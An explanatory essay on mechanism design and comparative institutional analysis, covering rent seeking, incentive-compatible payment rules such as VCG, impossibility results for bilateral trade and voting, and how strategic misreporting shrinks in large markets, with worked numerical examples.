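# Designing institutions that allocate resources among self-interested people

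## What an allocation institution must do, and why self-interest is the test

An allocation institution is a set of rules that turns people's reports and actions into a distribution of goods, work and rights. One example is a market, where people name prices, buy, sell and take jobs, and property changes hands as a result. Others are a ration office that hands out flour by family size, a tax code, a waiting list for transplants and a planning ministry that sets output targets for factories. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, grouped markets, regulation and a manager's orders inside a firm together as "allocation mechanisms". The prize went to Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a wanted result and works backwards to rules that would produce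 it. It is an open question whether anyone could design such rules for a whole society and do better than present markets and governments. Much of the difficulty is that people bend rules to their own advantage.

*The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole, 2013) collects a long list of scholars' definitions of "institution". The economist Douglass North's definition, "the rules of the game in a society", is close to the sense used above. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom usefully limited the rules that count to working rules, which people actually use, monitor and enforce. For example, a visitor could learn little about how people drive from a legal speed limit that no officer enforces.

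### Self-interest in markets and in governments

A firm with no competitors gains by selling less at a higher price, so some people go without goods even though they would have paid what those goods cost to make. A factory that pays nothing for the smoke it spreads over a town has no reason to consider the harm, so it pollutes too much. Everyone can use a public good at once, whether or not they paid for it, so people free-ride, enjoying the benefit and leaving the cost to others. Before the United States had its constitution, the central authority depended on voluntary contributions from the states, and free riding crippled it, as Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) recount in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*.

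The textbook answer in these cases is for government to regulate the monopoly, tax the smoke, and make the contributions compulsory. But legislators and regulators have interests of their own, and so do the firms that lobby them. Public choice theory is the study of politics on that assumption, and the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did much to found it.

Tullock came to the subject through estimates, begun in the 1950s, of what monopoly cost the American economy. The estimates were tiny, at 0.07 per cent of national product in one study and 0.01 per cent in another. The economist Robert Mundell remarked that if such results stood, someone would conclude that economics had ceased to matter, and Tullock opened *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008) with this worry. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) retells his explanation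 that the estimates missed what firms spend to gain a monopoly. Suppose a firm could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force out its rivals. It would do so, and a statistician would record a profit of $1 and conclude that monopoly hardly matters, although the $99 had produced nothing of value. Tullock cared most about what firms spend to win protection from the government, which he compared to theft. Theft only transfers the loot, but society also bears the cost of burglars' tools and householders' locks.

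Three journals rejected the paper. George Stigler, whose name economists now attach to the theory of capture, turned it down for the *Journal of Political Economy*, saying that its ideas were already well known. Capture is control of a rule-making or enforcing body by the people it should govern, or by its own staff. Econlib's biographical entry *Harold Demsetz* gives two American examples that look like capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board restricted the entry of new airlines, and the Federal Communications Commission held back cable television. A cartel would have asked for the same restrictions, but they don't prove that the existing firms controlled either agency, since officials may have had other reasons.

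Economists call the prize in these contests a rent, meaning a reward above what a person would accept, which they get because of what they know, what they control or what they can do unobserved. When a state caps imports, a licence to import carries a rent because the holder buys at the world price and sells at the higher domestic one. Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent seeking" for the competition over such prizes in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She roughly estimated that rents in India in 1964 equalled 7.3 per cent of national income, with most coming from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she used a sample of imports that cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 per cent markup, she valued the licences at 1,404 million, which scales up to about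 15 per cent of national product.

Those figures measure the size of the prizes, not how much people wasted pursuing them. Krueger's model assumes that people leave farming to chase licences until chasing them pays no better than farming. Write w for the farm wage, D for the number of people who do the work of importing, and S for the number who only seek licences. If the import trade earns a total margin T, entry stops when T = w(D + S). The people doing the work would have earned wD on the land, so the rent is T − wD = wS. This is what the seekers would have earned by farming, so on this assumption the entire rent is waste. If a minister gives the licences to relatives and nobody else competes for them, most of the rent is a transfer. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) therefore treats Krueger's kind of figure as an upper bound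 on rent seeking. The same caution applies even more strongly to *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984), which arrived at 30 to 45 per cent of national product for 1980–81 by counting all rents as losses.

### The objection to any replacement

Even with the numbers in doubt, these cases support an argument against anyone who wants to replace a market with an agency, an agency with a market, or either with something new:

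1. What an institution delivers depends on what people report and do under it.
2. The people who operate it are people too, with interests of their own.
3. New rules do not give anyone new motives.
4. So anyone judging a replacement must assume that the motives that distorted the old institution are still there, among its operators as well as its participants.

The third step is the most open to dispute, and researchers who study shared pastures and fisheries doubt that people are as selfish as it suggests. It still seems a prudent assumption for design, because rules that work only for generous people are fragile.

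Even if all four steps are right, they establish only how to judge a replacement, not that it will do badly, because the same motives can produce different results under different rules. *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019) illustrates this with a parent dividing a cake between two children, Alice and Bob. The parent wants each child to think they have at least half, but doesn't know how the cake looks to them, and pieces that seem equal to an adult may not seem equal to Bob. The remedy, which is thousands of years old, is to have Bob cut the cake and Alice choose a piece. Bob knows that Alice will take the bigger piece if there is one, so he cuts two that he values equally, and Alice takes whichever she prefers. The division is fair even though both children still want as much cake as they can get.

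Krueger's import licences show the same thing with less happy results. Where governments allotted licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build plant and leave it idle. Where governments divided licences among all applicants, too many undersized importers crowded into the trade. Where officials decided case by case, firms could travel to the capital, pay bribes, and hire officials' relatives or the officials themselves once they retired. The firms wanted the same thing each time, and the waste took a different form under each rule. A tariff set to admit the same quantity of imports would leave no licences to chase, and in Krueger's model the country then has just as many imports and more food. (Tullock's argument applies to the tariff in its turn, since firms will spend money to obtain one.)

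In mechanism design, a mechanism is a set of rules with two parts, which Hurwicz (2007) sets out in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*: the strategies open to each participant (what they may do or report), and an outcome function g that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. If the participants choose s₁, …, sₙ, the outcome is g(s₁, …, sₙ), and participant i values it at uᵢ(g(s₁, …, sₙ)). Legislators can change the permitted strategies and g, but not uᵢ, which is the person's own valuation of outcomes. The designer's job is to choose rules that produce the outcome the designer wants even when each participant cares only about their own uᵢ.

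### Comparing real systems with real systems

A designer can easily make the unfair comparison between new rules at their theoretical best and the record of a system that people have exploited for decades. The economist Harold Demsetz criticized this habit in a 1969 essay, the opening of which appears in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). He called it the "nirvana approach", in which people find a discrepancy between an ideal and the real world and conclude that the real world is inefficient. The alternative is to compare real arrangements with each other. Demsetz thought people who don't do this tend to believe that the grass is greener elsewhere, that lunch is free, or that people could be different.

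Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) goes through Demsetz's criticism of a 1962 paper on invention by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow counted the risks that insurance markets leave uncovered as a failure. Demsetz objected that people with full insurance have less reason to be careful, so some gap in coverage may be the cheapest way to keep them careful. To show a failure, Arrow needed to name an arrangement that copes better with the same carelessness. Demsetz added that nobody could yet predict how the government bodies that would replace the market would behave.

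Demsetz had critics of markets in mind, but the rule applies equally to their defenders. He considered removing a legal monopoly a safer kind of proposal, partly because it was credible that "the monopoly can be eliminated". Public choice theory gives reason to doubt that. Tullock recalled that he and Buchanan had published a paper in 1968 on why consumers would lose the contest to abolish a monopoly once the government had created it. Cole found a larger lapse in Demsetz's well-known 1967 case for private property. Demsetz discussed at length what it would cost a group to agree on rules for a resource it held in common, including the cost of dealing with holdouts, but then favoured private ownership without estimating the cost of establishing it. Cole argued that this left the case unproven, though private ownership might still be the better choice.

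Cole also cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who wanted courts to compensate many more owners for losses from regulation. Another scholar, Neil Komesar, replied that this would require an enormous judiciary, and that most property owners might be better off with the legislature's mistakes. Cole warned that without such comparisons, policy keeps moving from market failure to a government remedy and, when the remedy fails, back to the market. The economist Ronald Coase thought economists would make little progress until they accepted that they were choosing between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

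### Hidden information and hidden action

Every real arrangement faces two obstacles, whoever owns it. One is hidden information, meaning facts, such as costs or wants, that one participant knows and others cannot check. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) works through a small example. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two.

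If a seller who values the object at $0 and the buyer are both honest, the price is $10 half the time and $50 the other half, an average of $30. If the seller claims $80 instead, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45, so he lies. A buyer with a value of $100 has the same reason to claim $20. If both lie, the mediator recommends no sale, which is inefficient because a trade would have made both better off.

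The other obstacle is hidden action, or moral hazard, which is behaviour, such as effort or theft, that others cannot fully observe. Owners cannot watch a manager all day, and Myerson noted that good management may require giving managers a valuable stake in the enterprise. That stake can be a rent, which somebody has to pay for. Economists call rules incentive-compatible when they overcome both obstacles, so that each participant does best by reporting honestly and acting as asked, a standard the mediator's halfway price does not meet.

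### Six tests

The objection can be turned into six questions about any proposed institution.

1. *Honest reports.* Do people gain by misstating what they want or what things cost them? Hurwicz credits the economist Paul Samuelson with spotting the trouble in one appealing scheme, under which people pay for a public good according to how much they say they want it. Each gains by claiming to want it less.
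2. *Effort.* Will people work, take care and keep their hands off the till when nobody can see them, and how large a rent does that take?
3. *Resistance to groups.* Rules that defeat a single liar may fail against collusion, in which several people coordinate their reports or actions at the expense of the rest. They may also fail against false identities. Where a government divides import licences among all applicants, an importer who registers three firms can collect three shares.
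4. *Funding and consent.* Budget balance requires that payments in and out cancel, with no outside subsidy or waste. The participation constraint requires that taking part leaves nobody worse off. Consent alone can be costly: the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) describes a proof that when a buyer and a seller have private valuations and either may walk away, in general no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade.
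5. *Large numbers.* Cutting and choosing suits two children. In some mechanisms that theorists have proved to work, Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out, each participant must report everybody's preferences, so the messages grow in proportion to the population, and nobody would plausibly know enough to write one.
6. *Obedient rule-keepers.* Do the people who run and enforce the rules have reason to follow them? Hurwicz stressed that participants can also make illegal moves, so even well-designed rules need enforcers, who may need watching themselves.

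An economist can ask all six questions about an auction, whose rules fit on a page. For a whole society, it is hard even to work out what the rules would lead to. Postlewaite and Schmeidler observe that the delegates who wrote the American constitution spent much of their time arguing about which outcomes a given set of rules would produce, more than about which outcomes they preferred. The delegates were knowledgeable and had all seen voluntary contributions fail, but they still could not list every move open to the players or agree on the results.

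## Payment rules that make honest reporting worthwhile, and their limits

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so everyone has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that this reason disappears if the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, gives the example of a winner who bids 10 when the highest losing bid is 8, and therefore pays 8.

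Suppose a bidder values the object at 10. Her bid decides whether she wins, but the highest rival bid sets the price. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then she wins at a loss. Bidding 7 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 10, and then she misses a profitable purchase. Bidding honestly is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for her whatever the others do. She doesn't need to guess their bids or spend money finding out about them.

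### Paying for the effect on others

The price of 8 also equals the value the other bidders lose because the winner takes part, since without her the runner-up would have had an object worth 8 to him. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) applied the same idea to public goods, and economists call the general version the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule. Everyone reports what each possible decision is worth to them in money. The organizer picks the decision with the highest reported total, and each person pays an amount equal to the loss their report imposes on everyone else.

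In symbols, let v̂ⱼ(x) be the value that person j reports for decision x, and let x* be the decision with the highest total. Person i pays

max over x of Σ v̂ⱼ(x) − Σ v̂ⱼ(x*), with both sums taken over everyone except i.

Person i's payment is the highest total value the others could have had without i, minus the total they actually get. Person i's gain is then vᵢ(x*) + Σ v̂ⱼ(x*), minus a term that i's report cannot change. If i reports honestly, the organizer maximizes the same sum that i wants to maximize, so i cannot gain more by lying.

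Ana, Ben and Chloe are considering a streetlight that costs 90. They would split the cost equally, paying 30 each. The values they place on the streetlight, minus their shares of the cost, add up to 15, so they build it.

| Resident | Value | Value minus the 30 share | Sum of the other two | VCG payment | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | +30 | −15 | 15 | +15 |
| Ben | 35 | +5 | +10 | 0 | +5 |
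| Chloe | 10 | −20 | +35 | 0 | −20 |

Only Ana is decisive. Without her report, the total would be −15 and the streetlight would not be built, so she pays the 15 that the other two lose between them when it is. Chloe loses 20, but exaggerating would not make her better off. If she claimed a net value of −40, the total would fall to −5 and the project would fail. She would then be decisive and owe the 35 that Ana and Ben would lose, which is more than the 20 she would avoid losing.

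### Why the money has to leave

Ana's 15 cannot go back to the residents without rewarding dishonesty. If they split it equally, each would get 5, but Ben could raise his share to almost 10 by reporting −9 instead of +5. The total would still be positive, at +1, so the streetlight would go up, and Ana would owe 29. As the Nobel Prize Committee noted, sharing out the surplus destroys the incentive to be honest, but throwing it away is inefficient. Here the streetlight creates a gain of 15 and Ana pays 15, so if her payment is thrown away, the three residents together end up no better off than if they had built nothing. They could give the money to another street that had no say in the decision, but when a decision involves a whole society, there are no outsiders to receive it.

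The Committee describes another version, in which each person pays the cost of the project minus the values everyone else reports. Ana pays 90 − 45 = 45, Ben pays 90 − 70 = 20, and Chloe receives 5. Each gains 15, the full social gain from the project, so nobody loses or has a reason to lie. But the payments cover only 60 of the project's cost of 90.

No other payment formula will balance the budget while keeping results efficient and honesty a dominant strategy. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that every rule with those two properties belongs to the family that Groves had proposed. In that family, each person receives the total value that the others report for the chosen decision, minus a charge. The designer can vary only this charge, which must depend only on the others' reports.

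Suppose there are two neighbours. Their net values could be anything, but reports of +10 and −10 are enough to show why no charge works. Each neighbour pays the charge whether or not the project goes ahead, and receives the other's net value if it does. For payments in and out to cancel, the two charges must add up to the sum of the two net values if the project goes ahead, and to zero if it doesn't.

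1. When both report +10, the charges must total 20. When both report −10, they must total zero.
2. When one reports +10 and the other −10, the charges must total zero, whichever neighbour is the keen one.
3. Each neighbour's charge depends only on the other's report, so there are just four charges to set, and each pair of cases uses all four once.
4. The cases with matching reports therefore require the four charges to total 20, and the cases with opposite reports require the same four to total zero.

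### Groups that lie together

VCG prevents people from gaining by lying alone, but not by coordinating their lies. Suppose Ana and Ben each overstate their value by 100, reporting +130 and +105. The project would now go ahead without either one's report, so neither is decisive and both pay nothing. Ana saves 15, and Ben, who would have paid nothing anyway, can ask her for a share of it. Chloe is no worse off, because the streetlight would have been built anyway. But if it shone into her bedroom and made her net value −80, the honest total would be −45, and the same two lies would still get the streetlight built without Ana or Ben paying anything.

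In a second-price auction, two bidders who value an object at 10 and 8 can agree that the one with the lower value will not bid. If the highest bid from anyone else is 3, the winner pays 3 instead of 8. Dealers call such a group a ring. Graham and Marshall (1987) analysed rings at second-price auctions and at auctions with rising bids, and noted that allegations of collusion at auctions were widespread.

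When several items are for sale, bidders who would lose by bidding honestly can profit by colluding. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine a government selling two radio licences. One large firm will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, and two small firms value one licence each at $0.5 billion. With honest bids, the large firm wins. If each small firm instead bids $2 billion, each gets a licence and pays nothing because, according to the bids, its presence doesn't reduce the value the others can get, which is $2 billion with or without it. One firm could do the same by posing as two. Even if the small firms really did value a licence at $2 billion each, the government would receive nothing, despite having three bidders.

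These failures depend on the large firm needing both licences together. If it valued each one separately at $1 billion, the small firms would have to pay $1 billion apiece, and lying would cost them more than they gained. Ausubel and Milgrom found that, in general, the weaknesses disappear when every bidder treats the items as substitutes, but a single bidder who doesn't can bring them back. Such bidders are normal in an economy where farmers need land and water together.

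### The revelation principle

VCG is one of endlessly many possible mechanisms, some of which involve haggling, bluffing or bidding over several rounds. The revelation principle lets economists prove things about all of them at once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. The principle is that for any Nash equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism in which people report their private information, and honest reporting is an equilibrium that produces the same outcomes.

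To see why, imagine a mediator who asks each person for the truth and then plays the original game for them, using the strategies they would have used, including any bluffs. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could have gained in the original game by playing as though they were someone else. In an equilibrium nobody can gain that way, so nobody can gain by lying to the mediator.

Myerson's example, in which the mediator's halfway price gave both sides a reason to lie, shows how useful this is. Myerson found the best plan available for the same seller (with a value of $0 or $80) and buyer ($20 or $100) by searching only among rules that give no one a reason to lie. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer $100, they trade at $50. If only one of them reports being keen (the seller at $0 or the buyer at $100), the mediator recommends a sale five times in six, at a price that gives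 the keen one the whole gain. A seller with a value of $0 expects $33.33 whether he is honest or claims $80, so he has no reason to lie. The mediator must deliberately cancel one in six of these worthwhile sales, but by the revelation principle, no other rules could lose fewer, however much haggling they allowed.

### Choosing without money

VCG also assumes that people can pay, and that the amount of money a decision is worth to them does not depend on how rich they are. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) studied rules without payments for choosing among at least three options, where any option can win and people may rank the options in any order. They proved that honesty is a dominant strategy only under dictatorship, in which one person, named in advance, always gets their favourite.

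Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose a use for a vacant lot. From best to worst, Ana ranks the options clinic, park, school; Ben ranks them park, school, clinic; and Chloe ranks them school, clinic, park. Assume only that if two of the three put the same option first, it wins.

- If the rule picks the clinic, Ben has got his last choice. He can claim that the school is his favourite, which gives it a majority together with Chloe's vote, and he prefers that result.
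- If the rule picks the park, Chloe can do the same by claiming to want the clinic most.
- If the rule picks the school, Ana can do it by claiming to want the park most.

Someone gains by lying whatever the rule picks. The full theorem extends this from rules that respect majorities to every rule except dictatorship.

The way out is to find problems in which people's wants have a known shape. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, discusses one such problem, dividing a scarce resource when each person has an ideal amount and dislikes getting more or less. Suppose there are 12 hours of machine time and three people who want 2, 6 and 9 hours. Under the "uniform rule", the organizer sets a common ceiling, here 5 hours, and everyone gets the smaller of their request and the ceiling, so they get 2, 5 and 5 hours. Nobody gains by asking for more, because those who hit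 the ceiling already get as much as they can. This is the only efficient rule that gives nobody a reason to lie and ignores people's names. But if everyone just wants as much as possible, the rule gives equal shares, however different their needs.

Payments allow more than this, but they also have a limit. Novikov cites a theorem by Kevin Roberts that applies when there are three or more options and people may value them in any way. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, the designer must choose the option with the highest sum of reported values, though the sum may include fixed weights for particular people or fixed bonuses for particular options. A designer who always favoured whoever was worst off would give people a reason to lie.

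### Trade that either side may refuse

Private goods bring a similar difficulty. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off and always reach an efficient result. The argument is easiest to follow with one object, worth 0 to its owner and 100 to a buyer.

1. If both are honest, an efficient rule must have them trade. Since neither may lose, the price must lie between 0 and 100.
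2. Suppose the price is 60. The seller could have claimed that the object was worth 90 to him.
3. The buyer's value would still be higher, so the rule must still have them trade, and now at 90 or more. The seller gains by lying, and the same trick works against any price below 100.
4. If the price is 100, the buyer could have claimed a value of 50 and paid no more than that.

Both lies are safe only for someone who knows the other person's value. A seller who claims 90 without knowing the buyer's value may lose the sale, so honesty could still be his best policy on average. Economists therefore also study a weaker requirement called Bayesian incentive compatibility. It requires that honesty be each person's best policy on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest.

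Under this weaker requirement, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a scheme in 1979 that achieves full efficiency with a balanced budget, which VCG could not. Each person receives a payment equal to the benefit that their report brings to the others on average, and the others fund it. The amount the others pay does not depend on their own reports, so it gives them no reason to lie.

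Take a buyer who values an object at v and a seller who values it at c, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The object changes hands whenever v is higher, and the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not it does. A buyer who reports r gets the object with probability r, so her expected gain is vr − r²/2 plus a constant, which is highest when r = v. For the same reason, the seller also does best by reporting honestly. But a buyer with a value of 0 never gets the object and still expects to pay 1/12, and a seller with a value of 1 also expects to lose 1/12. Both would rather stay away, so participation has to be compulsory.

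Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that ensuring efficient trade between a buyer and a seller with private valuations requires either forcing them to participate or subsidizing the trade.

1. If every worthwhile trade takes place, the average gain from trade is 1/6.
2. A buyer can always copy the report of someone who values the object slightly less. She would get it as often and pay as much as that person, and enjoy it slightly more. To keep her honest, the rule must let her expected gain rise with v at a rate equal to her chance of getting the object.
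3. Under full efficiency that chance is v. A buyer who can refuse to take part must therefore expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.
4. The seller must expect 1/6 on average for the same reasons.
5. Together they need 1/3, and trade creates only 1/6. An outsider has to supply the other 1/6.

In steps 3 and 4, the buyer and seller must receive a rent because of what they know. Without a subsidy, the best possible rule has them trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84 per cent of the ideal. This rule loses seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

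A simple procedure reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, whenever their values leave them any chance of trading. A seller with a value of 0.3 then asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they don't trade. If the pair can trade only through a broker, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the broker's most profitable rule allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. This cuts the average gain to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of it.

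Their theorem covers any buyer and seller whose ranges of possible values overlap, as long as every value in each range is possible. Manea and Maskin (2022) list it with work from 1979, by Green and Laffont and by Laffont and Maskin, that found the same conflict between efficiency, consent and a balanced budget in other models. The conflict depends on who owns what at the start. In Myerson's example, if the person with a value of $20 or $100 owned the object instead, a fixed price of $50 would bring about every worthwhile trade. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, showed that co-owners can settle efficiently who buys out whom if none starts with too large a share. The theorem also assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to a person however many they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption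 and found cases where efficient trade is possible. Some private bargains can therefore be efficient, but a designer cannot count on these exceptions across a whole economy.

### Rules that do not ask for the truth

Groves and John Ledyard took another route in 1977, and stopped asking for honest reports. In the simplest version, as Hurwicz describes it, each participant just names a number within certain limits. Suppose a town is deciding how large to make a park, and the numbers people name add up to its size. Each person pays three things:

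- an equal share of the cost;
- a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between their number and the average of everyone else's;
- a negative amount, or rebate, that depends only on how much the others disagree among themselves.

Groves and Ledyard chose the penalties and rebates so that they cancel and the budget balances. In a Nash equilibrium, each person names the number at which a slightly larger park would be worth just what it adds to their bill. Naming a higher number would raise the penalty for people above the average and lower it for people below, and these effects cancel over the whole town. So the total value of a slightly larger park equals the added cost, which is the condition for an efficient size.

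This answers Samuelson's worry that people will always understate their interest in a public good, but nobody has a dominant strategy, because the best number to name depends on what the others name. People must either know a good deal about one another or find the equilibrium by trial and error. The rule also needs at least three participants, and it can leave someone worse off than if there were no park. Hurwicz showed in 1979 that other rules of this kind can avoid this last problem by reaching equilibria in which everyone pays for each unit what one more unit is worth to them.

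A rule may also have bad equilibria alongside the good one. When a buyer and a seller each name a price, in one equilibrium the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0. They never trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own price. The Nobel Prize Committee cites a proof that this procedure has infinitely many equilibria, with gains ranging from the best possible down to zero. In 1977, Eric Maskin worked out the conditions under which a designer can find rules whose Nash equilibria all give the desired result. Like Groves and Ledyard's, his answer applies to participants who know one another's preferences.

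### What the designer has to know

The scheme of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet works only if the designer knows how likely each value is. Suppose the designer sets the payment at 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2, believing that the seller's value could be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the buyer knows it is always below 1/2. If the seller is honest, a report of r up to 1/2 gets the buyer the object with probability 2r, and a buyer with a low value does best to report twice her true value. A buyer who values the object at 0.2 therefore reports 0.4, and in half of her purchases the seller values the object more than she does.

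Robert Wilson, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on auctions, objected in 1987 to theories that take this kind of knowledge for granted, and hoped for rules that need less of it. In an extreme case noted by Novikov, a designer who knows exactly how people's values are correlated can usually take their entire gain. Many economists regard this result as a sign that the models assume too much.

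Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris made Wilson's objection precise in 2005 by asking what a designer can achieve whatever the participants believe about one another. For a wide class of problems, they found that a rule works under all such beliefs only if honesty is best for each person even when they know everyone else's information, provided the others report honestly. When people know their own values, this is the same as requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy, so the limits that Hurwicz, Green and Laffont found apply again.

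This caution reduces the gains from trade between the buyer and seller. A designer can announce a price of 1/2 and let them trade if both agree. Each has a dominant strategy, neither can lose, and no outside money is needed. The average gain is 1/8, or 75 per cent of the ideal, compared with 84 per cent for the best rule that relies on beliefs. A poorly chosen price prevents some good trades but gives nobody a reason to lie. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that prices fixed in advance are essentially the only two-trader rules that have all these properties.

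A dominant strategy is also of little use if people don't recognize it, and in laboratory second-price auctions many people bid more than the object is worth to them. Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where someone might first depart from it, the worst possible outcome of sticking to it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. A rule is "obviously strategy-proof" if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy.

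An auction in which the price rises until only one bidder remains meets this standard. While the price is below her value, a bidder gets nothing if she leaves, and if she stays she can still leave later without losing anything. The sealed second-price auction does not meet the standard, although it gives the same result when everyone bids sensibly. For a bidder whose value is 10, the worst outcome of bidding honestly is to lose and gain nothing, while the best outcome of bidding 12 is to win at a price of 1. This comparison makes overbidding look attractive, and to see that it doesn't help, she has to consider each possible rival bid separately. In Li's experiments, people played their dominant strategy more often in the rising-price auction. The standard also excludes some well-known rules that make honesty a dominant strategy, including "top trading cycles", a procedure for swapping houses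 or school places without money.

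## What changes as the number of participants grows

When one buyer faces one seller, each has considerable influence over the price, and even the best rule lost about 16 per cent of the possible gains from trade in the last section's example. In a large market, that influence nearly disappears. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) considers a market in which people report how much they would buy or sell at each price, and an organizer finds the prices at which supply equals demand. People can usually gain by misreporting. For example, a baker can push the price of flour down a little by understating how much he wants. But as the number of consumers grows, the most any one of them can gain this way approaches zero, provided that small changes in the economy don't make prices jump.

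### How fast the waste disappears

This leaves open whether a market needs ten traders or ten million. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, answered the question for a simple market with m buyers and m sellers, each trading at most one item. Everyone names a price at the same time. The organizer ranks all 2m prices from lowest to highest and sets the market price at the (m + 1)th. Suppose two sellers ask for 0.2 and 0.5, and two buyers bid 0.4 and 0.7. The third-lowest price is 0.5, so the seller who asked for 0.2 sells to the buyer who bid 0.7, at a price of 0.5.

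A seller trades only when the price is above what she asked for, so her asking price never sets the price she gets, and honesty is a dominant strategy for her. A buyer's bid sometimes does set the price he pays, so he bids less than his value. In a larger market, more bids are likely to be close to his, so lowering his bid is more likely to drop it below someone else's and lose him the purchase. If there are m buyers and m sellers, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which each buyer bids m/(m + 1) times his value. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.40 in a market of two buyers and two sellers, and about 0.55 in a market of ten and ten.

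The table gives the percentage of the possible gains from trade that the traders miss on average.

| Buyers and sellers | Double auction | Best possible rule | Fixed price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 21.9 |
| 4 and 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 18.3 |
| 6 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 16.1 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 13.5 |
| 12 and 12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 12.6 |

A fixed price gives every trader a dominant strategy, but when more people want to buy than sell, the organizer has to choose among the buyers by lot, and those who value the good most may miss out. As a result, in a market with twelve buyers and twelve sellers, requiring a dominant strategy for everyone wastes about 70 times as much of the potential gains from trade as letting traders misreport their values slightly.

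In other double auctions, both sides misreport. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams showed in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (1994) that misreports still shrink in proportion to 1/m, and the waste in proportion to 1/m². Doubling the number of traders therefore halves the misreports and cuts the waste to about a quarter. The waste shrinks faster because small misreports block only a few trades, and those trades would have produced the smallest gains.

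These results require many traders on both sides of the market. Williams later found that the limit on misreporting depends on the side with fewer traders, so a million households buying from two power companies may not behave like a large market. Private knowledge can also give a trader influence over prices. In the model of *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies*, a few producers know something that others don't, and they can move prices because their behaviour reveals it. This influence also shrinks as the economy grows and more producers share the knowledge.

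### Honesty in large groups

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish extended the idea beyond markets in 2019. They call a rule "strategy-proof in the large" if, with enough participants, honesty is close to the best policy on average, whatever the probabilities of the others' reports. A rule meets this standard if nobody would prefer what another participant gets, because a person too small to affect the overall result can, by lying, only get what the rule gives to someone else.

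Suppose a government sells thousands of identical fishing permits. If all winners pay the same market-clearing price, no winner envies another, and small bidders have almost nothing to gain by misreporting what a permit is worth to them. If winners pay their own bids, those who bid high envy those who got the same permit for less. However many bidders there are, everyone then has a reason to bid just above the lowest price they expect to win.

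Allocating bundles by lottery is harder than allocating single items. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) gives the example of a college assigning two students to two single rooms, A and B, for four years. The college offers the first student an equal chance of having A every year or B every year, and the second an equal chance of alternating between the rooms starting with A or starting with B. Each room has one occupant on average each year, but the college cannot keep both promises, because the students would always end up in the same room in two of the four years. The remedy is to hold a lottery over complete plans that cover everyone.

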